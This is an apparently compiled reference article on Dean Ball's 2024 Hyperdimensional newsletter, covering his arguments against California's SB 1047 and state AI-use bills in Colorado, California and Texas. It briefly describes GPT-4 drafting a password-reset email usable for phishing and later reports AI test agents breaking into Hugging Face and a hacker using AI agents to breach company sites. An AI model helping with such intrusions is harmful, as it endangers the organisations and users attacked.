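# Dean W. Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024: SB 1047 and state AI bills

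## The newsletter, its author and SB 1047

Hyperdimensional is a newsletter about artificial intelligence and public policy. Dean W. Ball, an American policy analyst, started it on Substack in January 2024. Over the following months he became a prominent critic of Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill that would have made the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Ball also wrote about state bills to regulate how businesses use AI.

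### Ball and the newsletter

Ball came to AI from state and local policy. He graduated from Hamilton College with a history degree in 2014, spent about six years at the Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, and then ran the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation. When the newsletter began, he was senior program manager of the State and Local Governance Initiative at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to a launch notice from the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sat. Until then, he had mostly managed researchers in his think-tank work. By the summer of 2023 he wanted to write about AI policy full time, partly because he feared that governments would use AI as a pretext to extend to software the controls he thought had already stifled innovation in the physical world. In *One Down, Many To Go* (2024), published that December on the Foundation for American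 Innovation's site, he recalled that he lost out on a job he had hoped for on 8 January 2024 and set up the newsletter the next day. It started with 40 subscribers and had more than 3,200 by that December.

Ball was at Hoover for roughly the first three months of the newsletter's first year, before he moved to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. His first post on SB 1047, Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, came out in the week of the bill's introduction in February, with a note that nothing in the newsletter was on behalf of Hoover or Stanford. The Alexander Hamilton Institute later announced that he would join Mercatus at the start of April, and by the end of that month the Mercatus Center's *Dean Ball*, a staff page, listed him as a research fellow. At least fifteen of the year's posts predate the move. A common account wrongly places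 him at Mercatus for the whole year. The mistake may go back to Ball himself, who dates the start of his writing career to the Mercatus fellowship in *Biography*, on his own website. The move slightly changed the newsletter's standing, since at Hoover it was a sideline that Ball kept apart from his job, while Mercatus listed its posts among his work. Ball later moved to the White House, and he wrote *The Silent Consensus* (2026) as Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI.

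In the opening post of Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that he wanted to make "an informed case for techno-optimism", explain the technical realities of AI, draw on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, and describe AI's risks on the basis of evidence. He described his perspective as classical liberal and pro-progress, but he still saw a role for government, mainly in providing security, upholding the rule of law and protecting property. He doubted that the state could ensure that AI's spread through society was "beneficial", because he did not think anyone knew what the word concretely meant in that context. He planned to publish about one post a week, all of them free.

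Ball kept up the pace, publishing 58 posts in 2024. Hyperdimensional's *Sitemap* lists 59 entries for the year, but one is a placeholder titled "Coming soon". (Ball's own count was already 58 on 19 December, with one essay still to come, so he probably included the placeholder.) He wrote about open-source AI, brain-computer technology, deepfakes, Apple's Vision Pro headset and whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build. He also discussed what followed for AI when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. Only three titles contain "SB 1047", though several more concern California bills.

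### What SB 1047 required

The bill was aimed at frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its drafters identified them mainly by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion. In February, Ball thought this might be too high to cover even GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

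Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. These models are called open-weight, though Ball and the bill's drafters usually wrote "open-source". Once the weights are public, the developer cannot switch off other people's copies or stop anyone from fine-tuning them (training them further on new data), which can remove safeguards. Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about what duties a developer has to the public for a model it no longer controls.

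Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) on 7 February. The version that reached the governor seven months later, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), changed or omitted most of the provisions that Ball had quoted in his first post.

SB 1047's definition of a "covered model" narrowed between February and June. In February it covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. It also covered models that fell below the threshold on a specific benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability". There was no minimum cost, so a small company that matched a frontier model cheaply could have come under the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's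 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analysed the 20 March version, which still included the benchmark test. By June the test had been removed, and a model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure, except for inflation adjustments.

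The harms in view stayed much the same. The final text called them "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
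- other harms of comparable gravity.

The final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

Under the February text, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after others modified it. One way to do this was to show that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe. The developer then certified its reasoning to the state under penalty of perjury. By March, the text also treated a developer that erred in good faith as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

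A developer that could not make the determination had more duties. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, follow all applicable guidance from government, industry and expert practice, and write a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not start training.

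Lawmakers later removed the exemption, called the "limited duty exemption" by June, along with the ban on training. In the final text, every developer of a covered model had the same basic duties, which still included cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a written protocol, now with a redacted copy for the public. In August, lawmakers replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Nathan Calvin explained the choice in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Reasonable care, he wrote, is the most common standard in existing liability law and depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the developer's place. "Assurance" sounds more like a promise about the result. A court applying the final text would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had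 followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols.

The February version of SB 1047 required a developer without a safety determination to put in place, before release, reasonable safeguards against anyone using the model, or a modified version of it, to cause critical harm. It prohibited release while an unreasonable risk remained. The final text kept that prohibition and required the developer, before release, to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care in implementing safeguards. It also required the developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2026. Both versions required the developer to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

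The main August change for open-weight models was a spending threshold for fine-tuning. Someone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model was not a "developer" and had no duties under the bill. Calvin wrote that the original developer would be liable for what others did with a modified copy only if its own model had materially enabled the harm.

The February text of SB 1047 created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology to review certifications, issue guidance and accredit outside auditors, funded by fees on developers. The June plan put the Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The August amendments abolished the Division, enlarged the Board to nine members and had the existing Government Operations Agency write regulations for the Board to approve. The same amendments removed the perjury provision. Developers would instead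 send the Attorney General a "statement of compliance", subject only to existing law on false filings.

**Penalties.** Both versions let the Attorney General sue. Under the February version, a court could order a developer to stop, or to delete a model, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while fines had no such condition. The final text applied the condition to fines instead. Injunctions could come earlier, for example to make a developer fix an egregious vulnerability, as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) noted. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million floor.

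The bill also covered anyone running a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough in theory to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in about eleven and a half days. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and how it paid, ask about the business purpose, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work. The February text also required cluster operators and model developers to publish uniform price schedules, but the August amendments dropped that requirement. Both versions protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

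### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, before the heaviest rewriting. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill passed by narrower margins after the August amendments, 48–16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30–9 in the Senate the next day.

Supporters described the bill as a modest precaution against extreme risks. SafeSecureAI's campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, conceded that existing models lacked the dangerous capabilities in question, but argued that models trained in the next couple of years might have them, so the few companies building such models should start taking narrow precautions now. It also stressed that developers would assess their own models and need no agency's approval. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's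 staff analysis for a June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), called the requirements "not onerous" because they broadly matched procedures that the companies already claimed to follow. Wiener argued that a law was needed because voluntary promises can't be enforced. He repeated this after the veto in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, and cited the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

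Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected above all to regulating models according to their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". A large model doing something basic would face strict standards whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener on the need for action, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

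Wiener complained that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two objections are compatible, though, because a threshold based on size can catch harmless uses of big models and miss dangerous small ones. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that regulating uses would work no better against catastrophe, because a sufficiently general model can be used for almost any task once it is public, and nobody can enforce limits on its use if its weights are open. Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, did not believe that Newsom would have signed a broader one. Dean Ball was the only commentator he had found who was willing to take at least some of the governor's explanation as sincere.

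## Ball's arguments against SB 1047 and how they changed

Ball and Mowshowitz had been arguing about SB 1047 since February. Hyperdimensional's first post on the bill drew attention mostly because the economist Tyler Cowen linked to it on his blog, Marginal Revolution. Mowshowitz answered that critics of AI bills always pick the most extreme reading and assume officials will enforce it to the letter. Ball replied the following week in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He called Mowshowitz thoughtful, noted that they disagreed profoundly about existential risk from AI, and tried to keep to the text of the bill.

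Mowshowitz mainly argued that if courts enforced every American law strictly, everyone would be in jail within the week. Ball replied that assuming strict enforcement was the only workable way he could see to analyse a new law on a subject with almost no case law. He added that officials enforce plenty of laws as written, as anyone who has tried to build a nuclear plant knows. Where they don't, somebody has to decide when to be lenient, and Ball expected politics to sway those decisions as AI became more contentious. Lawsuits can narrow a badly worded law, but they can also bankrupt a young company.

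Ball's approach seems right for a bill still in draft, since legislators can fix only the wording, and they fixed much of it over the next six months. But Ball didn't always follow this approach. He skipped the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence because he expected courts to narrow it, and his argument about perjury went against the literal wording of the law.

### Start-ups and the benchmark test

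Safety advocates had defended a high computing threshold by saying that only rich companies would have to comply. Ball pointed out that the February benchmark test undermined this defense because it ignored cost, and the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was state of the art in 2022 and had hundreds of billions of parameters. By early 2024, he wrote, a new open model with a small fraction of the parameters matched or beat it almost every week. If the same thing happened to frontier models, the bill would cover start-ups too.

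Mowshowitz replied that no open-weight model came close to OpenAI's, and that the companies with reason to worry were ones like Mistral and Meta. Ball thought this example supported his argument. Mistral was a French start-up less than a year old with, by his guess, fewer than 50 employees, while Meta had more than 60,000. He wanted more companies to challenge the leaders, and OpenAI itself had not been a leader a few years earlier.

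Ball's was the stronger reading of the February text, but he did not address the exemption for models that would score below one already known to be safe. Under that exemption, a start-up catching up with the previous year's best models might have had little to do beyond paperwork.

Part of Ball's description of the bill in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, published in May, was probably out of date. He still listed a third kind of covered model from the February text, one that used less computation and scored lower on benchmarks but had "similar general capability". The definition under discussion in early May appears to have had only two tests, one for models above 10^26 operations and one for models that could match what that much computation would have achieved in 2024. The clause he had found most baffling therefore seems to have been removed, though his worry about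 start-ups still applied.

In Hyperdimensional's comments, a reader who worked at a small AI company suggested that anyone able to pay for a covered model could also pay for a compliance team. Ball answered that such models would not cost hundreds of millions of dollars for long. That was a good answer to the February text, but the June amendments then removed the benchmark test and added the $100 million floor. Under the amended text, falling costs would remove models from the bill's coverage instead of bringing start-ups under it.

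Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributed the cost test to cheaper computing, which is close to Ball's reasoning. But it wrongly described the original definition as based only on computing power, leaving out the clause that had worried him.

### Ruling out misuse

The February exemption required developers to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities. Ball argued that nobody could do this for a general tool, because a model's usefulness in an attack depends on things its developer can't see, such as the target's defenses and the user's intentions.

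Ball tested this on GPT-4 with a request that a hacker with poor English might make. The request, in broken English, claimed to come from the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and asked for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote the email. A hacker would then only have to add a malicious link and forge the real director's address. Nothing in the request looks wrong, since a genuine IT director might send the same one. Ball added that developers can forecast rough benchmark scores before training but not every specific ability, and that Apple couldn't promise that a MacBook it hadn't yet built would never cause substantial harm.

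The example supports Ball's argument less than he wanted. Under the definition he quoted in the same post, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Any fluent English speaker could write a password-reset email, and so could a much weaker model. A reader later made a similar point about the amended bill, which excluded harms from information that people could get elsewhere.

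The problem is more serious for a model that can find the flaw in the plant's software and write the code to exploit it. Such a model would give an attacker real help, and its developer would still struggle to tell an attacker from a security engineer, so it matters a great deal how sure the developer had to be. Ball asked how anyone could "possibly be sure", but the bill didn't demand certainty. Brookings noted that the later standard of "reasonable assurance" came with an explicit statement that it did not mean full or practical certainty.

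Ball and Mowshowitz also disagreed about what a developer had to do before training. Mowshowitz saw no precautionary rule at that stage. He read the bill as letting a developer that couldn't show in advance that a model was safe certify it after training. Ball replied by quoting the section. It listed nine duties for a developer without a safety determination, and Ball was right that they began before training. But a developer could still train a model without first proving it safe, as Mowshowitz said, if it met those duties and no unreasonable risk remained.

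### Perjury

Ball wrote in February that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. In the rebuttal he put the penalty at four years in jail and complained that Mowshowitz had left it out. If he was right, this was the most alarming part of the bill, because developers would have to sign a statement that, by his account, no one could be sure was true, and would go to prison if it proved false.

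But a mistake isn't perjury. As Brookings explained, a California prosecutor must prove that the defendant wilfully said something they knew to be false. Wiener likewise told the start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, who also opposed the bill, that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model would not count. In the rebuttal, Ball himself asked how a guess about the future could be "knowingly false testimony" and suggested that the provision might not stand. He then said that he would read the bill as written, but a perjury clause read that way still requires that the person knew the statement was false.

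By March the bill also included its protection for good-faith errors, which Ball's May post does not mention. He argued instead that the Frontier Model Division could shape perjury trials by drafting jury instructions, and quoted the factors it would have to consider. These included how rigorous a developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and whether following it might have prevented a particular harm. These factors belong in a negligence suit and have little to do with whether someone lied, so the passage is weak support for his claim.

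He also cited the Senate Appropriations Committee, which had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses. This confirms that the bill extended a crime, which nobody disputed, but not that the crime covered honest mistakes.

Brookings conceded that an ambitious prosecutor might have abused the perjury clause, although perjury charges are rare and convictions even rarer. Lawmakers removed the clause in August. Ball's argument about perjury deserved a correction more than any of his others, but he didn't mention perjury in his post on the amended bill.

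### Open-weight models

The first post began with the claim that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Ball reasoned that a developer without the exemption would need safeguards that held even in modified copies of its model, which nobody can promise once the weights are public. An open source developer would therefore need the exemption, but to get it, the developer would have to rule out hazardous capabilities even after other people modified the model. In May, Ball called this a catch-22.

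Mowshowitz objected that the bill would ban no existing open-weight model and would place no duties on developers who built on someone else's model. Ball was unsure about the second point but accepted it for the sake of argument. He wrote that he had been thinking of the coming years and should have said "new open-source foundation models", meaning the large general models on which others build. The correction removes most open releases from his claim but keeps the part that matters most in the long run, since the freedom to modify foundation models is of little use if nobody can release new ones.

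Later amendments also narrowed the shutdown requirement, which critics such as Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, had argued would kill open-source AI. The final text limited it to models "controlled by a developer". Brookings still expected the bill to make open release harder wherever a jury would think it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. It said this could well happen, because people can remove the safeguards from current open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But it defended the bill on the grounds that existing liability law might already require the same care.

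In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in August, Ball no longer described the bill as outlawing anything. He wrote that openly releasing future frontier models would be "challenging, if not impossible", and that the bill put open models in "a kind of purgatory". For example, he expected opponents of open models to exploit a yearly letter in which developers had to tell the Attorney General how their safety plans might fall short.

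By then the two sides mostly agreed on the facts. The bill would discourage some open releases of very capable models. Whether that was a fault depended on Ball's assumption, stated at the start, that open-source AI is good for both innovation and safety.

### The regulator

Ball's argument about the regulator hardly depends on how a bill is drafted. He made it in June in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, and applied it to any agency that regulates AI models. It starts from two assumptions. The first is that over ten to twenty years, and perhaps sooner, AI will clash with the economic interests of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. The second is that regulators are open to pressure from those groups and from politicians who depend on them.

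In Ball's scenario, the Frontier Model Division opens and the catastrophes don't happen. Its staff can't approve or reject models, only file companies' paperwork, and they want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The Division has no power over schools, but it has the state's expertise on frontier models. Ball expected the AI tutors to run on those same models, because large general systems tend to outperform specialised ones. Officials therefore re-examine a company's safety certificate. They easily find a weakness because experts disagree about good practice, and a subpoena or lawsuit follows. At the next session, legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

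The Division could change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, and Ball also thought it might lower the threshold until the bill covered almost any company selling AI for schools or legal services. In a version that a reader quoted to him, this power began only in 2027, and the $10 million floor that lawmakers added in August largely prevented such an expansion. After the bill replaced the Division with the Board of Frontier Models, Ball wrote that the Division still existed "in all but name", and he expected the Board's guidance to become rules.

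One reader shared Ball's fears but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a scandal broke and no agency existed, politicians would panic and write broader rules subject to all the same bad incentives. No AI companies lobby the regulator in Ball's June story, although in February he had named large corporations as the most likely to capture one. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can check his forecast against what the Division would have done. Only an amendment that removed the regulator could have answered his argument.

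### Known facts and the burden of proof

Ball's August post opens with a comparison. Suppose that in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh, a law had made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm that people did with their machines. The computer industry would be worse today, he wrote, and Wiener knew it. (The comparison is loose, since the amended bill asked for reasonable care and did not make developers answer for every harm.)

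He then allowed that AI might be different. Models might become so dangerous that releasing them without extensive government-mandated testing would be wildly irresponsible. Open release might become too risky, and a company such as Meta might go ahead anyway. He wrote that something like the amended SB 1047 would then be one of the least burdensome ways to reduce the danger. He did not believe that this was the situation in 2024, and he thought that policy should respond to known facts, not to anyone's guesses, including his own, about an uncertain technology. He considered Geoffrey Hinton's opinion a kind of evidence, but nowhere near enough.

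Ball put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters because of how software had grown. Programmers could release their work without asking permission, and open-source licences let them disclaim liability for what others did with it. He considered even a light attack on those practices radical, and thought regulators who made one might go further.

Ball's rule of waiting for undeniable facts is weakest on timing. Supporters of SB 1047 expected dangerous models within a couple of years, and a safety law does little good if it arrives after them. If the first undeniable fact is a disaster, the rule fails in the case it is meant to handle. Newsom made much the same point in his veto message, although the veto gave Ball the result he wanted. Ball promised to update his views if evidence showed that the more dangerous world was arriving, but he didn't specify what evidence would be enough.

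### Did Ball's view become more nuanced?

Ball's tone on SB 1047 changed over the year, but not steadily. The February rebuttal was courteous. In May he called the Senate vote a "silly and sad milestone" and led with the cost of imprisoning people. The August post was the most generous of the series and also the most bitter. He called Anthropic's letter proposing amendments sensible, said he had hoped for a compromise, and believed supporters who told him they saw the bill as a bare minimum. But he also accused legislators of wanting to feel important, and he closed by repeating the title of his first post.

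On 30 September, the day after the veto, Ball took a friendlier tone towards the AI safety movement. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called it a "long-term friend" of anyone who wants technology to transform society for the better. He said he had written this consistently, and his treatment of Mowshowitz in February partly supports that. He was also friendlier because he wanted to dissuade some of the bill's supporters, who were talking of joining forces with unions and other critics of AI to pass something much broader.

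Much of the change in Ball's arguments about the bill's components came from changes to the bill itself. Before the August amendments, he told a reader that it had "been improved a great deal", and he stopped raising his complaints about benchmarks and perjury, but he found new ones. By his reading of Anthropic's letter, a developer's liability would have depended largely on how its safety plan compared with its peers' plans. In the final text the plan was one consideration among several, and he feared that this would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault. This fear was overstated, because the bill's standard of reasonable care is a test of fault with centuries of precedent. He had a stronger point when he asked whether California should receive the results of weapons-related safety tests that might be classified under federal law.

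After the veto, Ball proposed breaking the bill into smaller pieces, starting with audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he called transparency about safety plans a good idea that had come out of the bill. His view of transparency had not changed much, since in February he had already mentioned a forthcoming article of his in favour of reporting requirements for frontier models. His position on audits changed a little more, as in August he had wanted to leave them to the federal government.

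Ball opposed the bill in February, May and August, and called Newsom wise to veto it. In August he wrote that his main criticisms had barely changed: the regulator would be political, the bill demanded compliance with safety standards that didn't exist, and its liability rules would hurt open models. He wondered whether he was simply reacting to the sight of any compromise on a bill he had always thought flawed. But the basis for his opposition did change. In February he argued that the bill was a bad way to deal with AI's dangers. By August he accepted that something like it could be justified if the dangers were great enough, which made his opposition depend on evidence.

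### The evidence since 2024

Ball had asked for known facts, and on cyberattacks there are now quite a few. Lawfare reports that Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of trusted organisations, so that they could patch their software before others got access, and that Mozilla reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox as a result. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in October a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. These cases are far more serious than a well-written phishing email, and they make the first of Ball's "maybes", that releasing some models without extensive testing would be irresponsible, much harder to dismiss. They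 are weaker evidence about open weights, since Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents were not open models, and they don't show that SB 1047 would have prevented any of the break-ins.

Ball has changed his position, at least in part. In 2025 he supported SB 53, the California bill that succeeded SB 1047, after a new generation of "reasoning" models impressed him. That September he told 80,000 Hours, a podcast with ties to the effective altruism movement, that even a regulation sceptic like him was concerned about where AI was heading. He still worried about locking in bad arrangements too early.

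Ball set out his view of catastrophic risk most fully in *2023*, an essay from early 2026 named after the year in which he formed his views. He expects machines to become more intelligent than people, probably within a decade, but thinks it highly unlikely that they could wipe out or enslave humanity. He argues that even a superintelligence would need experiments, money and time, because some complex systems can't be predicted faster than they unfold and much useful knowledge inside organisations is unwritten. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to the essay, objects that an AI would only have to be better than humans to defeat humanity, not all-knowing or all-powerful.

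Ball also writes in the essay that he expects malicious use of AI to cause many kinds of harm, some of which "might very well be catastrophic". This matters more for SB 1047, which was about such harms and did not depend on a belief in extinction. In June 2026, he announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he was joining OpenAI to run a team whose work includes catastrophic risk. He wrote that the years up to late 2025 or early 2026 had been AI governance on "easy mode".

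## Ball on state bills that regulate the use of AI

Ball disliked use-based regulation even more than SB 1047. Such laws attach duties to what people do with an AI system, such as screening job applicants or pricing insurance, whatever the size of the model. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored how people used a model. The next day, in Hyperdimensional, Ball warned that this reasoning might lead to "regulatory neuroticism", with officials documenting and assessing every use of AI whether or not this did any good. Limiting the rules to "high-stakes" uses didn't reassure him, because American officials already count casinos and ballparks as critical infrastructure.

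### Colorado's SB 205

Colorado enacted the first broad law of this kind, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), or SB 205, in May 2024. It defines a "consequential decision" as one that significantly affects whether a consumer gets education, a job, credit, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or the cost or terms of getting it. An AI system is high-risk if it makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A "deployer" is anyone doing business in Colorado who uses a high-risk system.

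The bills aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because it includes "impact", the definition covers disparate impact, which is a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

A bank that scores loan applicants with a model would be a deployer, since the score helps determine who gets credit. SB 205 required such a bank to take reasonable care against discrimination, run a risk-management programme and complete an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a written report on the system's purpose, intended uses, data, known limits and risks of discrimination. The bank had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It also had to tell applicants about the system beforehand,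 give rejected applicants the main reasons, and let them correct their data and appeal, to a human if feasible. If the Attorney General sued, a bank that had followed these rules had a presumption in its favour.

### California's AB 3211

Ball's first long post on a state AI bill other than SB 1047 that summer was about deepfakes, not discrimination. AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, had passed the California Assembly unanimously. In *California's Other Big AI Bill*, published in late July, he called it in some ways "considerably more aggressive" than SB 1047, as the Alexander Hamilton Institute reported. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), an analysis of the June version, the bill required:

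- AI providers to embed a "maximally indelible" watermark, a hidden record of origin, in everything their systems generated;
- AI systems to store online a digital fingerprint of any output that someone could mistake for human work;
- chatbots to get the user's consent to talking with an AI before every conversation;
- hosting sites to refuse any system that didn't add watermarks;
- platforms with at least a million Californian users to label what people posted;
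- makers of recording devices to offer watermarks.

A violation could cost $1 million or five percent of annual global revenue, whichever was greater.

Ball argued in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, a guest version of the post, that watermarks didn't work well enough for this. A screenshot removes the data attached to an image, and light editing can remove a pattern hidden in text. The bill also had no size threshold, so a graduate student's model for predicting DNA sequences would have had to watermark DNA. Developers of open-weight models couldn't record outputs they never saw, and Hugging Face might have had to take down most of its generative models.

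These objections follow the bill's wording closely. Ball overstated one of them when he expected platforms to label a fake as authentic once somebody had stripped its watermark. The June text required platforms to label such a file as of unknown origin, though a user could still lie when asked about it. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz cited Ball's critique as one of the more measured and detailed attacks on the bill.

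Ball accepted that deceptive deepfakes were a real problem and suggested that Wicks return the next year with a narrower bill. The committee's examples were fake nude images of schoolgirls and a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay home. Even so, the bill's opponents included Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, as well as the technology industry.

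The legislature adjourned at the end of August without taking up AB 3211 but passed a similar measure, SB 942, as Bloomberg Law's *Comprehensive AI Watermarking Legislation Passed in California* (2024) reported. Newsom signed it on 19 September. Mayer Brown's *New California Law Will Require AI Transparency and Disclosure Measures* (2024) lists its main requirements as a detection tool, a hidden disclosure in generated content and the option of a visible one. In 2025 Wicks won passage of another bill, AB 853, which contained milder versions of AB 3211's requirements for hosting sites, platforms and recording devices.

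### Impact assessments as a "Trojan horse"

In early August, Ball criticized the idea behind the Colorado law. Senator Ted Cruz had just proposed an amendment to bar federal agencies from requiring disparate-impact assessments of AI. Ball supported its aim, though he thought parts of it read like a tweet thread. His post *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* calls these assessments a "Trojan horse" and perhaps the worst possible way to regulate AI, worse even than SB 1047.

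Ball first argued that the assessments would apply broadly, because "essential services" can include plumbers and electricians and "algorithm" can mean almost any software. He added that many proposals treat any difference in outcomes between groups as evidence of discrimination. Since almost every way of making decisions produces some difference, he argued, the state would always have grounds to intervene. It would be intervening in the business itself, because an algorithm's decisions are really the business's decisions.

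His evidence for the middle step was the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that openly sought protections beyond existing law. Colorado's SB 205 was more limited. It covered only *unlawful* impact and required reasonable care rather than equal outcomes. American law doesn't forbid every disparity. For example, under federal law an employer can defend a hiring test that has a disparate impact by showing that the test is job-related and necessary to the business.

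Ball also compared the assessments to the environmental reviews that have slowed American construction since the 1970s. But a project's opponents can sue over a faulty environmental review and delay the work, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under SB 205.

His criticism of SB 205's breadth was better founded. The bill counted an AI output as a substantial factor if it assisted in a decision and could change the result. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025), Ball asked whether this would include using ChatGPT to sort CVs, or a social network's choice of who sees a job advertisement. A Colorado task force spent months on the definition and reported "firm disagreement".

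He also asked what a model should be compared with when it is tested for bias. A loan model may be biased and still be fairer than the loan officers it replaces. An assessment of the model alone can't show whether using it would make things better or worse.

### The draft Texas bill

That autumn Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, released a draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA). Ball went through it at length in *Hold My Beer, California*.

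The draft covered developers of AI models, companies that distribute other people's models, and every deployer too large to be a small business by federal standards, a cutoff Ball put very roughly at $7.5 million in annual revenue. Open-weight developers were exempt only if they took "reasonable steps" to prevent high-risk uses, a phrase the draft didn't define. Consequential decisions now included those about food, water, electricity, transport, criminal sentencing and elections. Ball asked whether an electrician who writes bids with a chatbot would be affecting customers' access to a service. That may be so, but most electricians would have been exempt as small businesses.

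Developers had to report on how their systems might harm protected groups, and report again after every substantial modification. Deployers had to assess each high-stakes use twice a year, and again whenever the developer substantially changed the model. A company with ten such uses, on a model that changed twice a year, might have needed forty assessments annually. Colorado required one a year plus updates, and let a single assessment cover a group of comparable systems. A developer or distributor in Texas that had reason to suspect discrimination also had to stop it, if necessary by withdrawing the model.

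The draft also created a Texas AI Council that could make binding rules, including standards for "ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment". Ball considered the Council far more powerful than California's proposed Frontier Model Division, with authority over effectively every aspect of AI, and objected to it for the same political reasons. The draft tied the rules to the Council's duties under the act, but a mandate to define ethical AI still gives a regulator broad discretion.

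Ball claimed that the draft would outlaw GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. One clause prohibited any system that infers "or is capable of inferring" a person's emotions without that person's express consent. Every language model can detect emotion in text, and GPT-4o could also judge it from a face or a tone of voice. The ban applied regardless of a system's purpose, so it would cover GPT-4o even though OpenAI had not built it to infer emotions.

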